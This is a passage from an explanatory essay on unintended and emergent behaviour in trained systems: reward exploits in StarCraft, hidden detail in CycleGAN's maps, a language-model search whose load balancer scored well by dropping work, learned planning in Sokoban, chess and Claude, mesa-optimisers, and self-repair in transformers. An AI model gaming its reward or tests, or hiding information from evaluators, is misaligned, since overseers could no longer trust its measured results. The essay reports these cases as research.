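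That comparison is weaker than alternating days, and Fuenffinger's remark includes no figure for the winter strategy. The case may not even belong in this section. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* declines to count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because the controller may only have used predictions to choose its settings. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

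### The balloons that tacked

Loon's engineers had a clearer record of what their system did because they could watch it on a map. In *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, Candido (2019), the company's chief technology officer, writes that human operators tended to steer balloons along the straightest path they could. The automated navigation system sometimes made them zigzag, nearly reversing direction before going on, as a sailing boat tacks against the wind. The staff were so surprised that they overrode the system the first time. When they finally let a balloon finish the manoeuvre, it set a record for the fastest flight from Puerto Rico to Peru.

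In late 2017, while Loon was providing emergency service to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, Candido noticed four balloons loitering over empty sea. He suspected a configuration error, because balloons normally returned to the island by a long loop through South America. But the forecasts showed that the wind would soon change and carry the four balloons straight back. It did, and they arrived sooner than they would have by the usual route. Loon later added algorithms to encourage more loitering.

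None of this came from reinforcement learning. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes the older system as a mixture of machine learning, conventional control theory and rules that experts had built over many years. Bellemare (2020) explains that StationSeeker, its hand-written controller for reaching and staying near a target, looked for winds within 90 degrees of the target's direction, and so was "effectively tacking towards its destination". This tacking follows directly from the rule, yet Candido, who had helped to build the navigation system, still had to stare at a zigzag for a while to work out what it was for.

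Loon then trained a replacement by reinforcement learning, using tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In its first real test, over Peru in July 2019, the learned controller also tacked, and kept its balloon closer to the target than StationSeeker did. A longer test over the Pacific covered nearly 3,000 flight hours over 39 days. The learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did, and used less power.

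It did so by aiming to stay somewhere within range of the target with as little effort as possible, whereas StationSeeker went straight for the target, often overshot and had to come back. Candido had been unsure whether behaviour learned in a simulator would work in the real stratosphere. The flights showed that it could, though balloons remain hard to keep in place. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Loon's learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the target about 55% of the time on average.

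### StarCraft shields that grow back

The boat in CoastRunners circled because its targets reappeared. Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, found a similar source of repeated reward in their enemies' shields. The designers wanted the agents to win battles and rewarded them along the way for the health and shield points that enemy units lost. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields, so agents could earn reward for damaging the same shields again.

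Suppose an enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and each lost point earns 1 unit of reward. Killing it straight away earns 150. If the agents strip the shield, wait for it to regrow and strip it again, they earn another 50 each time, and they can still kill the enemy at the end. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to do this, letting enemies recover when they could have killed them. Deducting reward when a shield regrew would have cancelled the extra reward, for the same reason that a potential-based reward would have stopped the boat from circling.

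Agents still found an unintended strategy without the damage reward. In early experiments, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues saw rewards rise and assumed that their agents were learning to fight. The agents had instead learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over and won battles for them. The score was meant to reward the agents for winning, but it also rewarded them when the built-in player won. The researchers fixed this by changing how the software handled the boundary.

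### Hidden detail in a map

Unplanned strategies also occur in systems that do not act in an environment. CycleGAN, for example, converts images from one type to another, such as aerial photographs into maps. One network, $G$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $F$, turns the map back into a photograph. Training penalises differences between $x$ and $F(G(x))$, as well as maps that a third network, the discriminator, can distinguish from real ones. This is meant to make $G$ learn what buildings and roads are, since photographs and maps share that information.

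Chu and colleagues (2017), whose work Dharna and colleagues summarise, noticed that photographs reconstructed from generated maps kept much of the detail that a map should lose. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked plain grey on the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The network that made the map had encoded them as faint, rapid variations between neighbouring pixels, and the network that reconstructed the photograph had learned to decode them.

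The two penalties are enough to explain this, although words such as "hide" make it sound like a plot between the two networks. One penalty favoured maps that carried more detail, and the other discouraged detail that the discriminator could detect, so the way to satisfy both was to use faint patterns. This may not matter to somebody who only wants a map that looks right, but the accurate reconstruction does not prove that the network has learned to recognise buildings.

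### What anecdotes cannot show

Many of these cases come from the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Sixteen of its 26 accounts are new and told by the researchers involved, and the others come from published papers and interviews. It is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered similar stories from evolutionary computing and artificial life, including one about digital organisms that behaved differently when they were being tested.

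The two collections show that different search methods can find the same kind of loophole. In the earlier one, evolutionary search found a way for a six-legged robot to move quickly on its back, with its feet off the ground. In the newer one, researchers were looking for varied ways for a simulated humanoid to walk, and switched off the rule that ended a trial when it fell. They had assumed it could not move forward without foot contact, but it fell over and slid along on its hips.

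One well-documented case proves that an unexpected behaviour can occur. When researchers change one thing and the behaviour disappears, as with the tokamak's coils, they also learn something about its cause. But even many such cases cannot show how often unexpected behaviour occurs. If a researcher trains a thousand controllers and one does something bizarre, the researcher may submit that case, but nobody submits the other 999. The editors then choose the most striking submissions. Dharna and colleagues say their collection demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace", but it shows only that such behaviour occurs in many fields.

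For the same reason, the collection cannot show whether useful surprises are more common than harmful ones, or whether language models cause more trouble than older methods, although Dharna and colleagues argue that they "supercharge" it. The two collections are also not independent, since Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. To measure a rate, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a surprise and then count every run, including those without one.

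### Language models that rewrite systems code

The searches described so far made mostly blind changes. Google's AlphaEvolve and similar tools instead use a language model to propose changes, as FunSearch did in mathematics, and apply this method to the algorithms that run computer systems. A team at Berkeley calls this AI-driven research for systems and explains it in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers.

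The loop is still variation, scoring and selection. A program gives the language model a description of the problem and the code of a simulator, and marks the part to improve. The model rewrites that part, an evaluator runs the result on test workloads, and a database stores the code with its score. Another component picks earlier attempts to include in the next prompt. Because the model has learned a great deal about programming, even its failed attempts tend to be sensible programs, so the search needs far fewer attempts.

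The Berkeley team tried such tools on 11 problems from its laboratory's research. On nearly all of them, the search found solutions that beat the best existing algorithms, usually in under 12 hours and for less than $20. The team found that giving the search less help often led to better results, because a highly tuned starting point encouraged small tweaks and detailed hints narrowed the search.

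More freedom also leaves more room for loopholes. In the team's own experiments, one load balancer, a program that divides work among machines, seemed to perform well because it was dropping some of the work. A test that measured only speed would have ranked it highly. The article argues that systems research suits this kind of search because making a program faster rarely changes what it does, so researchers can run it and measure the speed. The load balancer was an exception. The team recommends testing for correctness as well, especially in unusual cases, and keeping some workloads back for a final check.

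### Same game, different objective

If the score selects the strategy, changing the score should change the strategy in a predictable direction. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) comes close to a controlled test of this and counts every run.

The main game, Cleanup, has ten players, a river and an orchard. Each apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and a player loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. Everybody benefits from cleaning, but only the cleaner loses points, so each player scores higher if somebody else does it. A language model writes a program that controls all ten players. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as a researcher who edits the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, runs the game, and keeps the changes that raise the score.

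Gallego used two scores. With $R_i$ as player $i$'s total points over a game of $H$ steps, they were

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_i R_i$$

The first, efficiency, rewards total output however unequally the players share it. The second, called maximin, counts only the worst-off player.

In all four Cleanup runs with the maximin score, the researcher model added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota. It added none in the four Cleanup runs with the efficiency score, or in four more efficiency runs on a second game. The sample is small, but if four of the eight Cleanup runs had developed the mechanism for reasons unrelated to the score, the chance that they would be exactly the four maximin runs would be 1 in 70.

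One rota used the formula

$$(\text{player number} + \lfloor \text{step}/T \rfloor) \bmod n$$

With ten players ($n = 10$) and shifts of 100 steps ($T = 100$), player 3 has the value 3 during the first shift, 4 during the second, and so on, returning to 0 after 9. If players clean whenever their value is 0 or 1, two players are always cleaning and all ten share the work equally.

When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the players' program, the maximin runs scored 3.16 on efficiency, while the runs that optimised efficiency directly scored 3.20. On equality, where 1 means identical totals, the maximin runs scored 0.98 and the efficiency runs scored 0.55. Someone looking only at total output would hardly have noticed the difference between a fair rota and a system in which some players did much better than others.

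The rota is unplanned only in a limited sense. Gallego's instructions to the researcher model did not mention fairness mechanisms, but the score counts only the worst-off player, which is an obvious reason to share out the cleaning. One program also controls all ten players, so none of them had to be persuaded to take a turn. Gallego therefore describes the rota as a solution to a scheduling problem and does not claim that selfish players would settle on it.

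The score alone did not determine the strategy either. Gallego also tried a method that could change only the first model's instructions, not its feedback or tools. With the maximin score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the program, this sometimes ended with all the agents cleaning and none eating. Equality was a perfect 1.00, and efficiency was −2.87.

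## Planning that networks learn without being told to plan

AlphaGo's engineers programmed its look-ahead search, and the hide-and-seek agents could learn to build their shelters early without such a search. But training could also produce a network that searches each time it acts, even though nobody programmed it to. This would be emergent optimisation in the strictest sense, but good play alone cannot prove that a network is searching.

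### What counts as a learned optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. Training produces the network's internal objective, so it may differ from the one the programmers specified.

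Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. A neural network could be like the bottle cap. If a table listed the move that a powerful search would choose in every chess position, someone could play exactly as well as the search by looking up each move, without considering any alternatives. No real network could hold such a table, but one that had learned many rules of thumb might play nearly as well on the positions that people usually test.

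### The Sokoban network

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Each of the network's three main layers keeps a small memory for every square of the grid and updates it using information from the surrounding squares. The network runs through these layers three times before each move and carries the memory over to the next move.

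The researchers tested for behaviour they would expect from a planner, leaving aside how the network produced it. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in procedure for simulating the future. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, even though it saw nothing new in that time.

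Extra computation on the same board might help a network that applies local rules, though it would not help one that had memorised a table of moves. Each update passes detailed information only between nearby squares, so more updates could help any computation that has to connect distant parts of the grid.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and found that early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle back to where it had started, without touching a box. They call this pacing. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, but lost 0.1 for every step, so pacing seemed wasteful.

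They suspected that training had favoured pacing because the network updates its memory at every step, whatever the agent does. Pacing gives it more updates before a push that the agent cannot undo. The reward makes this plausible, since two extra steps reduce it by 0.2 points. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, those steps break even if they raise the chance of finishing by two percentage points.

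To test this, the researchers gave the agent extra time by holding it still for six steps at the start of each level. About 75% of the early cycles disappeared, and the success rate rose by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

They also replaced individual cycles by making the agent stand still for as many steps as it would have spent walking the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, as long as the median solution to a training level. Finally, they retrained the network with standing still as an extra action, with a penalty as small as half that of a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps it spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant.

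These interventions make accident an unlikely explanation for most of the pacing, though it probably explains some of it, as Taufeeque and colleagues accept. They also call pacing "purposeful", but the tests don't establish that. Training could have made the agent wander in the kinds of position where wandering had helped before, without the network representing anywhere that its plan was unfinished.

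### Reading planned moves and changing them

To find out what the extra time is for, researchers have to look inside the network. Their main tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on another Sokoban network of this design. For any square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict that the event will never happen.

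Each probe sees the memory of only one square and has just 160 adjustable numbers, so it can hardly solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes that saw the board instead of the memory did far worse. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent stood still.

All of this is correlation. The information is there, but the network might not use it. The researchers therefore edited it. A probe scores each possible prediction $k$ by multiplying the square's activity $g$ by a vector of weights $w_k$, and they added that same vector to the activity:

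$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the score for $k$ from $w_k \cdot g$ to $w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$, so the network represents that prediction more strongly.

They tried this on hand-made levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction of the first step to the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. In levels where a box, rather than the agent, had two possible routes, the edits worked 56% to 81% of the time. Random vectors of similar size succeeded surprisingly often, about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, and their results varied a great deal. The difference was clearest for box routes in the last layer, where the probe's vectors succeeded 81% of the time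 and random ones 4%.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. The table shows their probes' F1 scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms (100 is perfect), and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
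| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing the information it read hardly ever changed what the agent did. Editing box directions had much more influence, and the probe for them could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Edits to the agent's direction worked far less often than in the tests by Bush and colleagues, who used simple levels and edited several squares. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, which may have left contradictory information on the others. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

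The box probe also helps explain the pacing. Its F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. So the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster while it paced, though a poor plan also has more room to improve.

### Plans without a visible comparison

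The network forms plans and acts on them, but to count as an optimiser it must also score alternatives against an objective. Bush and colleagues believe it evaluates its plans, because in some levels the arrows first follow a short route that is blocked and then switch to a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but found no sign that the network held two plans at once or had any signal for how good a plan was. They also found that the benefit of extra time did not correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

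In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that parts of the network's memory each stand for one direction. High activity at a square in one of these parts means that a box there will go that way. Learned connections extend planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They also put negative values at obstacles, which presumably keeps paths from running through them. This may be how a route bends around a wall without the network drawing up two complete routes and choosing between them. Q-routing found its detours in a similar way, through many small updates between neighbours, although people had written its update rule.

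Memorisation of levels is a poor explanation for these results. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage with probes so that it could handle bigger grids, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. It failed on zigzag corridors in grids of 16 by 16 or more, however much extra time it had. Learned heuristics remain a serious alternative explanation, because rules that extend a path from square to square are arguably heuristics themselves. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether a system needs to search to pursue a coherent objective.

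### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-built search, as AlphaGo did. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network chooses a move in a single pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It may look ahead, or it may only recognise features of good moves, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without working out what comes next. Its training data included the results of an earlier version's searches, so it was trained on the products of planning.

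The researchers kept 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They then changed each position slightly, choosing changes that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. The network keeps separate activity for each square, so they could copy one square's activity from the altered position into a run on the original. If the output changed a lot, that square's activity must have held important information.

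The network's choice of first move depended heavily on its activity at the square where the player's *second* move would land. Replacing that activity in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The average drop was only 0.55 for the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. A probe predicted where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

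The interventions make it hard to explain these moves by pattern recognition on the current position alone. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The interventions had weaker effects in the rest, so the network may have a mechanism specific to sacrifices. The study also followed only one line of play, so it did not test whether the network compares several lines.

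Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that a chess network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends strongly on the position. Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to see whether look-ahead had failed on them or had worked but something else had determined the move. According to its subtitle, learned priors "override" look-ahead.

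Designers can also teach a network to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that explores a graph. With $k$ layers, it looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is five steps with five layers and nine with six. Training can find this design, but the training data are worked examples that people selected, so the search is less surprising.

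### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, still plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. In one couplet, the model selected the word "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it, according to TWIML AI's interview with one of the researchers, *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents such strategies as learned in training rather than programmed by developers.

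When the team suppressed the internal features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". So the word was active early and shaped the line that led up to it. The model could do this without comparing several possible lines. The end of the first line might simply activate rhyming words, and the strongest of them then influences every later word. *What's the plan?* (2026), which tests several models on rhymes and on answering questions, allows for this kind of simple, heuristic planning.

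*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication of the effect in openly available models. It also reports that edits to the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, worked for recalling facts but failed for planning. A failed edit of this kind therefore does not show that a model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports rhyme planning in the Qwen3 family of models and argues that such planning emerges as models grow. Ameisen also worked on the original study, so this check is less independent.

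*Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets two standards for the same rhyming task. A place in the network is compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It counts as causally active only if replacing its activity with activity from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

A plan that the model writes out is weaker evidence of planning than either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play a game like noughts and crosses. In one game, the model wrote that its move would make the opponent block in the centre, which would force a win. The move was the best available, but the centre square was already full. The study attributes the play to features of the prompt rather than to an internal search of the board.

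### Gradient steps inside a transformer

Some small transformers contain something closer to an explicit objective, though it concerns predictions rather than actions. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, a hidden rule multiplies each item by a fixed matrix to give the next. The rule differs between sequences, so the network has to work it out from the items it has seen so far. One way is to start with a guess $\Phi$ and adjust it to reduce the error

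$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $s_{t'}$ is the item at position $t'$. Suppose the items are single numbers, 1, 2 and 4, and the guess starts at 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, which predicts that the next number is 4. A second step moves the guess to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. More steps bring them closer to the right answers, 2 and 8.

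Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can carry out one such step. When they trained such a layer only to predict the next item, it learned to carry out the step almost exactly. This evidence is stronger than correlation because the researchers could compare the trained weights directly with those in their proof.

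For deeper and more standard transformers, the evidence is mostly correlational. Probes predicted the next item better from later layers, and the networks' errors closely matched those of a more elaborate algorithm with as many steps as the network had layers. The main rival explanation is pattern matching, in which the network finds the most similar earlier item and copies what came after it. That method needs strongly non-linear attention and gets worse as the items' dimension increases. The researchers also intervened by replacing individual attention layers with linear ones. When the items had enough dimensions, replacing any layer but the first made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with pattern matching.

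This result depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform a gradient step if the starting items meet a certain condition. It also proves that the learned step recovers the true distribution only if those items meet a stricter condition.

These networks are small, and taking a fixed number of steps towards a better prediction is a modest form of search. But researchers can write down what the steps minimise. They can also read and edit the Sokoban network's plans for action, but Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a score that the network uses to rank them.

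## Networks that compensate when a part is removed

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a network does. They delete the part's output or replace it with something uninformative, run the network again, and treat the change in the result as a measure of the part's importance. In language models, ablation can make important parts look unimportant, because later parts make up for much of the loss in the same run, without retraining. This compensation is called self-repair.

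### A loss of 4 that looks like 1

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which each contain several attention heads, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word separately. Each head and MLP layer adds its output to a running state, which the network turns into a score for every possible next word at the end. Because the outputs add up, researchers can estimate how much each part contributes directly to the correct word's score.

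Suppose a head contributes 4 units directly to the score. When a researcher removes it, later parts add 3 units more, so the score falls by only 1. Anyone who takes that fall as the head's direct contribution understates it fourfold. A head that contributes only 2 units and gets no compensation would seem twice as important, because removing it lowers the score by 2. Rerouted traffic hid the slow link from the network's operators in the same way, by offsetting most of its effect on the measured result.

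Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

which here is −1 − (−4) = 3.

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across the effect while working out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They found three heads that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. They measured performance by how far the correct name's score exceeded the other name's.

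The researchers knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check that they had not missed any others. The margin between the names fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the correct name, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these eight already behaved much like name movers, and two copied both names equally.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found a somewhat larger drop in the margin, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their normal values, the margin fell by about 0.57 more. This is good evidence that the change in the backups causes part of the recovery.

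Some of the recovery comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the same names as the name movers but lower those names' scores. When the name movers are removed, these heads lower the correct name's score less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete played, and replaced an entire attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they admit the comparison is loose.

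They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's favoured word, but lower it less when an attention layer promoting that word is removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, but almost all of it there came from MLP layers lowering the score less, rather than from other attention layers taking over.

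This difference matters in the example with 4 units, where the later part could be either a backup that contributes nothing until the head is removed or a suppressor that subtracts 3 units whenever the head is active.

| Removed | Change in score with a backup | Change in score with a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| The head | −1 | −1 |
| The later part | 0 | +3 |
| Both | −4 | −1 |

Removing the head alone causes the same fall of 1 unit in both versions. In the version with a suppressor, the head writes 4 units directly, but the suppressor cancels 3 of them, so the head contributes only 1 unit overall in the intact network. The fall is therefore a fair measure of the head's overall contribution, but it understates the direct one.

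### How much comes back, and how reliably

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text, up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) per model. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's contribution, so the model did better without that head. They concluded that no simple rule or single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

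Part of the recovery comes from simple arithmetic. Before it calculates the final scores, the network divides the running state by a number proportional to the state's overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the other parts makes the state smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the state counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing but this step after it,

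$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The network has recovered almost two fifths of the drop, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They treat the figure as rough. They used only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because some values were extreme.

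Later heads and MLP layers provide the rest of the compensation. Within the MLP layers, a few neurons often provide much of it, usually by suppressing the correct word less. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons that matter vary with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens the researchers examined.

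### Why training would produce it

Language models don't lose attention heads in ordinary use, so the ability to compensate for a missing head looks like a waste of parameters. It isn't obvious why training would produce this ability.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's activity so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or anything like it, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. They conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way, and they call this "natural dropout".

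Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide some evidence against dropout as the explanation. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, even with nothing removed. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, and the researchers tentatively link this difference to the dropout in those models' designs. Dropout therefore went with less cancelling rather than more, though seven families are too few to settle the matter.

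Another explanation is that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the running state, which serves as a provisional answer. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the first to do so leaves less for the later ones to correct. If someone removes the first, the error remains for the next one to correct. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. The backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, and they start doing so on the original task when given the state that the name movers normally read. Some heads also contribute less when researchers feed the heads' own output back into them.

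Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not compensate for the removal of some basic attention heads, including induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. Gong and colleagues later found signs of compensation in the induction mechanism too, which makes it a slightly weaker counterexample.

The suppressors could explain self-repair even in a network that has never been damaged before. Training penalises a confident wrong answer heavily, so parts that lower confidence in the leading answer can help an intact network. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads serve this purpose. Patrawala and colleagues propose something similar for neighbouring layers, in which one layer writes several candidate ideas and the next removes those that don't fit the context. Under either proposal, self-repair would be a by-product of something useful, but neither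 team tested its idea directly.

### Repair or released pressure

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They turned the core's signal down in steps. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the core behaves normally, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for a matching statement with the opposite answer.

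If later parts switched on to replace a lost signal, their contribution should stay level for a while and then rise. Instead, for 68 of the 81 small units that the researchers tested, it followed roughly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative slope $\gamma$, and Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. A unit with a slope of −3 and no contribution of its own subtracts 3 in the intact network and nothing once the core's signal is gone, like the suppressor in the table. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the units' contributions at intermediate doses reasonably well.

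The result covers only one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose units whose effect on true-or-false words was easy to read. They also tested GPT-2 small on the two-name task, where seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. The other three may involve other mechanisms. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different experiment. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. Removing the output entirely turned opposition into support, most strongly in the early layers.

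In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two results may not conflict, because deleting a head shrinks the running state, while swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily shrink it.

Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of compensation might be artefacts of putting a network into a state it never normally reaches. They first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but the discovery about normalisation made them doubt it. Two newer results suggest that general disruption is not the full explanation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks of a vision model with making changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed, and found that compensation depended on the content of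 the change rather than its size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that GPT-2 XL compensated for heads that still worked but had been damaged by rounding their weights, though the rounding used deliberately poor settings.

The term "repair" therefore describes the result fairly but is misleading about much of the process. It fits best when a backup head takes on more of a missing head's job, though even then nobody has shown that the network detects damage or represents a goal of restoring its output. A component that normally offsets another's signal responds in the same way whether a researcher or an ordinary sentence weakened that signal.

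### Ablations that allow for compensation

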